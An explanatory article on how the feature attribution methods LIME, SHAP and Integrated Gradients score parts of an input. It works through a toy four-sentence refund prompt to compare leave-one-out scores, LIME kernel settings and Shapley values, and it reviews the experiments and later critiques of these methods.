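# LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients: how attribution methods score parts of an input, and what changes when the parts are sentences

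## What an attribution measures, and what must be fixed first

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for one particular input by giving each part of the input a number that estimates how much it contributed to that output. The parts, called features, can be columns of a table, pixels, words or whole sentences. Three of the best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016); SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017); and Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

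In an illustration from the LIME paper, a model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu, and the explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution formally. For a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a reference input x′, an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and the methods define it differently.

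An explanation of this kind is post hoc, meaning that it is produced for a model that is already finished. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts this with intrinsic interpretability, where the model's design helps to provide the explanation. A post hoc method cannot harm the model's performance, and an auditor can run it after something has gone wrong. But the survey acknowledges that critics accuse such methods of giving false explanations, since the model was not built to be explained.

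An attribution is also local, meaning that it concerns one input, whereas a global account describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. For example, a date might determine the outcome of one refund request but be irrelevant to most others the same model handles.

Attribution scores do not establish causes in the world, so a high score for sneezing does not mean that sneezing causes flu. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three readings that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. In their view, no standard method supports any of these without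 strong further assumptions about how the data arose. That seems a little strict for the first reading. Deleting a sentence from a prompt and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, and the change in output is an effect of the deletion, though it is not evidence about refunds or flu.

### A refund prompt and the choices behind its scores

Suppose a shop has a language model judge refund requests, and one request consists of four sentences:

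- A: The blender arrived broken.
- B: It was already in pieces when I opened the box.
- C: I am claiming within the 30 days allowed.
- D: The parcel was brown.

The model's answer is that the shop should pay. Before any method can score the four sentences, the analyst has to make several choices that the model does not determine.

The first is the target score, the single number that the attribution will explain. A number is needed because the model's reply is text, which can't be divided among four sentences. A common choice is the log-probability of a given reply, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability of one class and explain each class separately. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) lets the user pick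 one or more sentences of a longer response as the target, and describes the result as observational attribution rather than causal modelling. The scale also matters, because a method that averages over many edited versions of a prompt can rank the same sentences differently by probability than by log-probability. For example, a fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are the same size in log-probability (0.69), but in plain probability the first is 25 times the second.

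The next choice is which features to score. Here they are sentences, though they could have been words. The features in an explanation need not be the quantities the model computes with. LIME, for example, scores the presence or absence of a word even when the classifier uses a far less readable representation. A bad choice of features can make it impossible to show the real reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Scores for individual patches of a photograph can't explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole image.

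The baseline is the reference input that stands for a feature's absence. For a sentence, absence could mean deletion, a row of blanks, or a neutral sentence of the same length. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the need for one by the way people assign blame: to hold a cause responsible is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition they suggest an all-black image. How much hangs on this choice is clear from an example in Sarpong and Commey's survey. The model multiplies two numbers, f = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each number ½. Against the baseline (1, 0) it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because the first number no longer differs from its baseline. The model and the prediction have not changed, only the comparison. (The example also disposes of the "one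 unit" reading above. With the zero baseline x₁ has a score of ½, yet raising it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1.)

A mask records which features the analyst keeps and which the analyst removes. For sentences A, B, C and D, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) keeps A, B and D and removes C. The value function v assigns a target score to every possible mask. If absence means deletion, v is the model's score on the sentences that remain, but there are other ways to build it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found 26 published methods that work by simulating the removal of features. Some set a feature to zero, some blur it, some average over substitute values from data, and some train a separate model for each set of features.

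For the refund request, let the value function follow a simple rule. The score is 12 if C is present together with at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. The 12 is an invented figure that divides easily; one may read it as the rise in the log-probability of "pay the refund" above its level on an empty prompt. With a, b and c standing for the mask entries of the first three sentences, the rule is

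v = 12 · c · (a + b − ab).

D does not appear in the formula, so the sixteen masks of four sentences reduce to eight rows.

| A | B | C | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

A real model would never be this simple. With the toy model, we can see the whole function, so we can compare any set of scores with what the model does.

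### Leave-one-out

The plainest way to get from the table to scores is to run the model on the full prompt, delete one sentence, run it again and take the difference:

score of i = v(all sentences) − v(all sentences except i).

Without A the score is still 12, because B has the same effect, so A's leave-one-out score is 12 − 12 = 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Without C the score falls to 0, so C gets 12. D gets 0.

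This is a correct report of four deletions but a poor account of what the refund depends on, because A and D come out equal. D makes no difference under any mask, while A makes a difference of 12 whenever C is present and B is not. Deleting A and B together brings the score down to 0. This situation is called redundancy. Two features do the same job, so removing either one alone changes nothing. Redundancy is common in prose because people repeat themselves, and it is worse when the features are sentences rather than words, because one sentence can restate a whole fact.

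Adding up the scores does not reveal the problem, because completeness happens to hold here: 0 + 0 + 12 + 0 = 12. Completeness means that the scores sum to the target score on the input minus the target score on the baseline. If the customer had never written B, leave-one-out would give A, C and D scores of 12, 12 and 0. These sum to 24, although the total to be shared is still 12. A's score rises from 0 to 12 even though A itself is unchanged.

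This happens because leave-one-out uses very few rows of the table. Occlusion, the version for images, slides a patch across a picture and records how the prediction changes at each position. Sarpong and Commey point out that it measures what a feature adds to the complete set of the others and ignores every smaller set. Leave-one-out therefore needs only 5 runs of the model instead of 16 for four sentences, and 21 instead of 1,048,576 for twenty. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each have their own rule for whether A and B should get nothing, an equal share with C or something in between.

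Papers define leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) differently. *OrdShap* (2025) describes it as comparing a model's prediction with and without a feature. In Covert and colleagues' list, LOCO trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' losses over a dataset. The refund example uses one fixed model and one prompt throughout.

It also contains three things that are easy to confuse: A's mask entry, its score and its label. The mask entry is 1 in the full prompt because the sentence is present. The leave-one-out score is 0, but it could have been any real number. The label is a judgment based on that score: if the analyst decides to call every sentence with a score of 0 unimportant, A is labeled "not important". Masks and labels can also share the same notation. The system of Rezaee and colleagues ends by printing a list of ones and zeros over the prompt's sentences, which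 looks exactly like an input mask, but there a 1 means that the system judged the sentence influential.

### Five choices behind any set of scores

Sarpong and Commey sort the whole field by five mathematical choices, and they conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What a feature's absence means | SHAP |
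| Reference (baseline) | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | The route from baseline to input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which edited inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

The last row applies to methods that start from a neural network's output and distribute it backward layer by layer, keeping the total fixed. LIME and Integrated Gradients don't need a rule for this, and SHAP needs one only in a variant for deep networks. The first two rows overlap, because a value function that replaces absent features with reference values requires choosing those values first.

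The five do not include the target score or the feature, although the survey's reporting checklist mentions both. Covert and colleagues' scheme for removal-based methods does cover the target score. It has three parts: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to analyse, and how to summarise the effects in one number per feature. They treat the three choices as independent, and combined them in different ways to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Leave-one-out is one option for the third part. Replacing it with another option changes the scores even when the removals, the target, the model and the table stay the same.

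### Which of the three methods fit a surrogate

Surveys usually group LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients into families, but the grouping misleads readers about something that matters when interpreting the scores. Three standard tools are enough to correct this.

Linear regression takes examples, each with some inputs and an outcome, and finds the intercept and weights for which the intercept plus the weighted inputs comes closest to the outcomes, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Fitting one to the eight rows of the refund table would give a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. No choice of weights reproduces all eight rows, because how much A adds depends on whether B is present, and a plain weighted sum adds the same amount for A either way.

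A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, that give the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues call gradients a natural analogue of coefficients for a deep network.

A slope can only be computed for an input that can change by tiny amounts. A sentence is either in the prompt or not, so slopes are computed on token embeddings instead. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers can vary smoothly, even though the values in between don't correspond to any text. For text models, the Integrated Gradients paper suggests an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. Each token then receives one score for each number in its embedding. These have to be combined into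 a single score per token, which *OrdShap* does by averaging them.

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) classifies LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods and Integrated Gradients as a gradient method. It lists surrogate methods as a separate family, although LIME is also a surrogate method. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts all three under "post-hoc model-agnostic", but Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, which a company does not provide if it offers its model only through a text interface.

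LIME both perturbs the input to get examples and fits a surrogate to them. The name SHAP refers to a quantity more than a procedure. Its scores are Shapley values, and a feature's Shapley value is the value it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. There are several ways to estimate these scores. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear surrogate, with weights that Lundberg and Lee chose so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. Another method samples orderings and averages the feature's added value over them, with no regression.

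Some of the confusion has a respectable source. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier methods, LIME among them, all give explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ,

where each z is a mask entry and each φ a score. Integrated Gradients was not one of the six, but Sarpong and Commey write its scores in this form too, with the model's output at the baseline as φ₀. Anybody can do that once the scores exist. Integrated Gradients gets them by adding up slopes between the baseline and the input, and at no stage does it fit a surrogate.

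## LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

To compute LIME scores, the analyst runs the model on many versions of one input with different parts removed, uses regression to fit a linear surrogate to the results, and takes the surrogate's coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any classifier, so the analyst only needs to be able to query the model.

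### From a text to a list of weights

LIME first represents the text as a list with a 1 for each distinct word. Changing some of the 1s to 0s gives a mask, and deleting the corresponding words gives an edited text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the released code picks the masks. For a text with d distinct words, the code draws a number from 1 to d, all equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten are removed.

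The model then scores every edited text. The result is a table like the one for the refund request, with zeros and ones on the left and a real number on the right, but with only a sample of the possible rows. LIME has used binary inputs for text and real-number scores since 2016. A request for a "binary LIME" is ambiguous because it could mean presence-or-absence inputs, which LIME already uses, or yes-or-no labels, which are not part of the method.

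An edited text that lacks one word is better evidence about the model's behaviour near the original than a text that lacks nearly all of them. LIME weights the rows accordingly before fitting the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where f is the model and G is a family of simple candidate models g. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

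L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the edited texts z with their masks z′. Each squared error counts in proportion to πₓ(z), the kernel, which is a formula that turns distance into weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance between the original and the edited text, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only close neighbours count. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g uses more than K words, which limits the explanation to K words. Solving this exactly takes too long, so they first select K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero. They then fit the weights of those K words by least squares.

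The released LIME package does this slightly differently. According to its documentation, the final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients but doesn't push them to zero. To select six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, and to select more, it keeps those with the highest weights. The limit K can leave out a relevant feature when features are redundant. With K = 2, the refund explanation would contain C and either A or B. Since A and B are interchangeable, sampling noise would determine which one.

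### The default kernel

Mardaoui and Garreau give LIME's defaults for text as 5,000 samples, a cosine distance multiplied by 100, and a kernel width of 25. DIANNA's *lime_text*, which wraps the same explainer, has the same sample count and kernel width.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Between the full list of ones and a mask that keeps a share k of the words, it equals 1 − √k, whichever words those are. If half the words are gone, the distance is 1 − √0.5 = 0.293, or 29.3 after the multiplication, and the weight is

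exp(−29.3² / (2 · 25²)) ≈ 0.50.

The 2 in the denominator comes from Mardaoui and Garreau's account of the code. The 2016 formula lacks it and would give a weight of 0.25 when half the words are removed. With the 2 included, the weight is 0.87 when a quarter of the words are removed and 0.14 when three quarters are. The default neighbourhood is wide, because a text missing half its words still counts half as much as the original. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

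### LIME on the refund request

Four sentences have only sixteen masks, so there is no need to sample. Suppose the analyst uses each mask once and gives all of them equal weight. Each sentence's coefficient is then the average score with the sentence minus the average score without it. The four rows of the table with A present have scores of 0, 0, 12 and 12, which average 6. The four with A absent have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 12, which average 3. The coefficient for A is therefore 3, as is the coefficient for B. The coefficient for C is 9 − 0 = 9, and the coefficient for D is 0.

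These scores add up to 15, although the output rose by only 12 between the empty prompt and the full one. The missing piece is the intercept. The complete surrogate is

g = −3 + 3a + 3b + 9c,

which gives 12 for the full prompt, as it should, but −3 for the empty prompt, where the model gives 0. Least squares finds the best compromise over all the rows and doesn't force the surrogate to be right at either end. Completeness is not part of LIME's objective.

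Narrowing the kernel changes the scores. All rows but the last use each of the sixteen masks once, and none includes a ridge penalty.

| Masks and kernel | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks, equal weight | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All masks, width 25 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 11.16 | −0.03 | 17.07 |
| All masks, width 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 12.10 | 0.10 | 13.14 |
| All masks, width close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
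| LIME's own sampling, width 25 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 11.75 | 0.72 | 18.73 |

When the width is close to zero, the scores match those of leave-one-out. The surrogate has an intercept and four coefficients. As the width shrinks, the full prompt and the four single deletions come to outweigh all the other masks, and the surrogate's five numbers can match those five scores exactly. A's coefficient must then equal the full score minus the score without A, and that difference is 0. A ridge penalty of fixed size would complicate this, because it pulls the coefficients towards zero once the weights become tiny. Kernel SHAP uses a different weighting.

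The last row gives the scores that LIME's sampling scheme converges to with many samples. D scores 0.72, even though the model ignores it. The scheme first draws the number of sentences to delete, so whether D is present gives some information about how many of the others are present. Since no linear surrogate can reproduce the model, D's coefficient absorbs part of the error. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that when the model is a rule requiring certain words and the kernel is wide, irrelevant words get coefficients of order 1/d, where d is the number of distinct words. That is negligible for a review with a hundred distinct words but not for a prompt with four sentences.

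According to the README of the LIME repository, a coefficient can be read as the amount to subtract from the prediction when that part of the input is removed. In its example, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.58, the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11, and removing both should leave 0.31. (The subtraction actually gives 0.33. A blog post in the same repository has 0.57, 0.14 and 0.12, which do give 0.31.) This reading fails on the refund request. The equal-weight scores give A and B a coefficient of 3 each, so removing A should lower the output from 12 to 9, but it stays at 12. Removing both should leave 6, but it leaves 0.

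### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews, and kept 400 more reviews of each kind for testing. They limited the models to at most 10 words per prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. With 15,000 samples and explanations of 10 words, LIME recovered over 90% of those words for both kinds of model on both datasets. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged, as happens with leave-one-out in the refund example. The result is good evidence for LIME on small models whose few important words fit into the explanation, but weaker evidence for larger models.

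Other experiments tested whether explanations help people. One used two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many features that would not generalise, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the worse classifier. LIME showed that the original relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them from the atheism group. Crowd workers, 100 in each condition, compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the better one with both LIME and greedy explanations, though they did better with LIME.

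In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
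|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered both times, so being asked again may account for part of the change, but 12 to 25 is a large shift. The flaw the explanations revealed in this case was simple, visible and confined to one region of the picture.

### What LIME converges to on text

The 2016 paper left the theory of LIME for later, including the question of how many samples are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau analyze the text version and show that, with enough samples, the coefficients settle around fixed values, for which they derive a formula. These values depend on the model, the text and the settings, but not on the random sampling. Their analysis follows the default code except that it ignores feature selection.

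As a result, if a model is the sum of two others, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs, up to sampling noise. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. With a very wide kernel, a word scores high if the model's average output when that word is present exceeds the typical average when other words are present. This is close to the difference of averages that gave 3, 3, 9 and 0 above.

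For simple models the limit looks sensible. Mardaoui and Garreau take a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". All three words get large coefficients, with the largest for "food", and the other words get coefficients close to zero. They also analyze a linear model whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. For this model, a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because the code rescales a document's values after each deletion, so removing some words increases the values of the rest. These results don't extend to neural networks, which Mardaoui and Garreau leave for future work.

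### Variation from run to run

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that the kernel gives distant samples little weight. Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many samples are enough to guarantee a stable answer, but at the default kernel width of 25 the number is too large to be useful. That number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width divided by 100. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. This bound is for the worst case, and far fewer samples can be enough in practice. In 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched the theoretical values well.

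In the refund request, A and B are interchangeable, so any difference between their scores comes from random sampling. Under LIME's own sampling and a width of 25, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.6 with 100 samples and 0.08 with 5,000, against true scores of 3.13. If the model were exactly linear in the masks, the scores would not differ, because any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same line. Scores therefore vary between runs partly because the surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly.

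Even stable scores can depend on the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document as they changed the kernel width. It was negative at a width of about 10 and positive above 20. More samples would not remove this difference, because the coefficient converges to a different value at each width.

### Recent repairs

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to stabilise LIME. DLIME replaces random neighbours with deterministic or clustered ones, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests, BayLIME fits a Bayesian surrogate, and GLIME and OptiLIME revise the sampling or the weighting. Most of these methods still delete words, which Mihaila and colleagues consider the more fundamental problem. For example, deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary prose may respond unpredictably to such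 fragments, and LIME then fits the surrogate to those responses.

In LIME-LLM, a language model fills the gaps instead. For each mask it writes one new text, repeating the kept words verbatim and replacing the removed ones. The replacements are meant to preserve the original label in half of the texts ("neutral") and to push the classifier towards another label in the other half ("boundary"). The aim is fluent text for which the mask still records exactly which words were kept. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase freely, so syntax, vocabulary and tone can all change at once and the regression can't separate their effects.

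Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets, using BERT-based classifiers and 20 generated texts per explanation. They measured how well the scores ranked words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label above the other words. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

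| Dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain (toxicity) | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM does best in every row, but the LIME column is suspicious. Broken text should push LIME's ranking towards chance, not far below it, and reversing its ranking on CoLA would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. The evaluation probably read LIME's scores for one fixed class regardless of what the classifier predicted, though this is only a conjecture. The package's listing function does this unless the user specifies a label. Reading a fixed class would also explain the 0.510 on SST-2, where the two classes were balanced and half the rankings would be reversed.

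The kernel width reported for the baseline is also odd. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but in the package documentation that number is part of the formula for tables, which multiplies it by the square root of the number of columns. In the text explainer, a width of 0.75 would give a weight of about 0.003 to a twenty-word text with one word removed.

The experiment measures plausibility, since agreement with annotators does not establish what the classifier used. The repair also changes what a word's absence means. A language model has now replaced the word, sometimes under instructions to flip the label, so its choices affect the scores. With 20 texts, a sentence of twenty or more distinct words gives the regression more coefficients than data points, so the data cannot determine the coefficients without the penalty. In Mihaila and colleagues' results, the mixed kernel,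 which averages word overlap and similarity of meaning, is best on only one of the three datasets, although they report that it consistently helps.

Running LIME on a commercial language model is expensive because every sample is a paid query. In 2016, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of explaining 50 examples on GPT-4o, with 1,000 queries each, at more than $100. To reduce this cost, they run LIME on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain the expensive one.

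Using a cheap model to explain an expensive one is only reasonable if the two behave alike, so Liu and colleagues check this in two ways. They first run a statistical test on a sample of inputs to see whether the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanations. Fidelity is how often the surrogate predicts the expensive model's output on perturbed inputs. Then, for each new input, the two models must give the same answer. On a sentiment dataset, every cheap model that passed the test did meet the 90% threshold, but the test also rejected about a fifth of the models that met it. For GPT-4o, the best cheap model cut the cost by a factor of about 10 on sentiment but only about 5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Giving the same answer is weak evidence that two models rely on the same parts of the input, so the fidelity test is the more important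 check.

### Checks before using a LIME explanation

Along with the coefficients, the LIME package computes the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the original input. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with 1 for a perfect fit. A low value means that the coefficients describe a linear relationship the model doesn't follow. A high value doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The equal-weight surrogate for the refund request has an R² of 0.73 and predicts the model's output for the full prompt exactly, yet it is wrong on five of the table's eight rows. As the kernel width approaches zero, R² approaches 1 while A and B both drop to 0. It also helps to test the surrogate directly by deleting the top two or three features together, running the model, and comparing its output with the surrogate's prediction.

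Repeating the explanation with different seeds shows how much of it is sampling noise. The package draws a new seed each time unless the user sets one. Fixing the seed makes the output reproducible but no more accurate. Ten runs take little compute for a small classifier. If the order of the top features changes between runs, the sample is too small or the surrogate fits badly. An input of ten sentences or fewer has at most 1,024 possible masks, and running all of them removes the sampling noise.

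The kernel width needs a separate check, because a score can keep the same sign across every seed and still change sign at another width. According to the documentation of ELI5, a package with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Rerunning LIME at half and double the width is enough to reveal a case like "came", and a feature whose sign flips should not be reported as counting for or against the output. Any write-up should also state the settings, since packages have different defaults. Interpreto, which offers words or sentences as units, defaults to 100 perturbed texts and a perturbation probability of 0.5, so its LIME scores may not match those from the original package even for the same model and text.

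## SHAP: sharing the output by Shapley values

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in the early 1950s. In the refund request, the players are the four sentences, and the earnings are the 12-point difference between the full prompt and the empty one. LIME's scores for this request summed to between 12 and 18.73, depending on the kernel and the sampling. Shapley values always sum to 12 here, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a kernel width.

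### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose we add the sentences to an empty prompt one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the target score. A sentence's credit depends on the order, so its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. Four sentences have 24 orders, but adding D never changes the score, so we only need to average over the six orders of A, B and C.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
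|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The Shapley values of A, B, C and D are therefore 2, 2, 8 and 0. For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. A adds 12 when it joins {C} or {C, D} and nothing otherwise. Both sets have a fraction of 1/12, so A's value is 1 + 1 = 2.

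A's score of 2 is an average over many shorter prompts that the customer never wrote. It does not predict the effect of deleting A from the customer's own prompt, because that deletion changes nothing. The average does separate A from D, which leave-one-out could not do.

Repetition still affects the scores. Without B, A and C would get 6 each. Adding B lowers A to 2 and raises C to 8. When the customer says twice that the blender was broken, the two sentences together get only 4 points, down from 6 for A alone.

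### Why these numbers and no others

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
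- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its scores by that constant.

In the refund request, the dummy axiom gives D a score of 0, symmetry makes A and B equal, and efficiency sets the total at 12. That still permits 0, 0, 12, 0 (the leave-one-out scores) or 4, 4, 4, 0. Linearity settles the matter. Multiplying out the model's rule gives

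v = 12ac + 12bc − 12abc.

In the term 12ac, A and C have identical roles and the others have no effect, so A and C get 6 each. In 12bc, B and C get 6 each. In −12abc, all three get −4. The totals are 6 − 4 = 2 for A, 2 for B, and 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 for C.

Linearity is therefore the axiom that most determines the Shapley values, though it is the least obvious of the four as a principle of fairness. Together with the other axioms, it requires that when an effect occurs only if several features are all present, those features share it equally.

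### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers were explaining models with Shapley values before SHAP existed. Lundberg and Lee cite three such methods: Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence. Their own contribution was to connect these with LIME and other methods whose explanations are weighted sums of mask entries. Within that class, they showed, only Shapley values have three properties:

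- Local accuracy: the scores and the constant φ₀ sum to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the original input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before under every mask, its score does not fall.

The proof adapts a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. In the proof, φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent, which is 0 for the refund request. The equal-weight LIME surrogate does not meet this condition because its intercept is −3.

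The theorem takes the value function as fixed. Once the sixteen target scores are known, it determines how to share the 12 points, but it doesn't establish whether deletion was a good way to produce those scores. Much of the later criticism of SHAP concerns how the scores are produced.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgments. In one story, three men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and together earned $5, a dollar for each right answer by the top scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while leave-one-out gives $1, $0 and $0. In the other story, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backward through a network. The task was to assign credit, which gave a rule for fair division an advantage. The result concerns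 plausibility and doesn't establish whether credit is what a user of an explanation needs.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression that LIME uses. Lundberg and Lee worked out which kernel makes this possible. The complexity penalty has to go, and a mask that keeps s of the M features gets the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s features. With M = 4, a mask that keeps one sentence has a weight of 3 / (4 · 1 · 3) = 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has a weight of 3 / (6 · 2 · 2) = 1/8. At s = 0 and s = M the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on the empty prompt and the full one.

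| Sentences kept | Number of masks | Kernel SHAP weight | LIME weight, width 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | exact match required | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | exact match required | 1 |

Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, unlike LIME's, so a prompt containing only C gets the same weight as a prompt missing only C. SHAP is local in the sense that every edited prompt comes from one input, but it doesn't give more weight to the edits closest to that input.

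With these weights, a regression on all sixteen masks gives g = 2a + 2b + 8c. This surrogate imitates the model poorly. It matches the model on only two of the eight rows of the refund table, and for C alone it predicts 8 where the model gives 0. The Shapley values are still correct, because their meaning comes from the averaging.

The exact regression needs every mask, so for longer prompts Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of them. It draws masks with probabilities proportional to the kernel, which favours masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features. With twenty features, 14.8% of the masks drawn keep exactly one feature and only 2.8% keep exactly ten.

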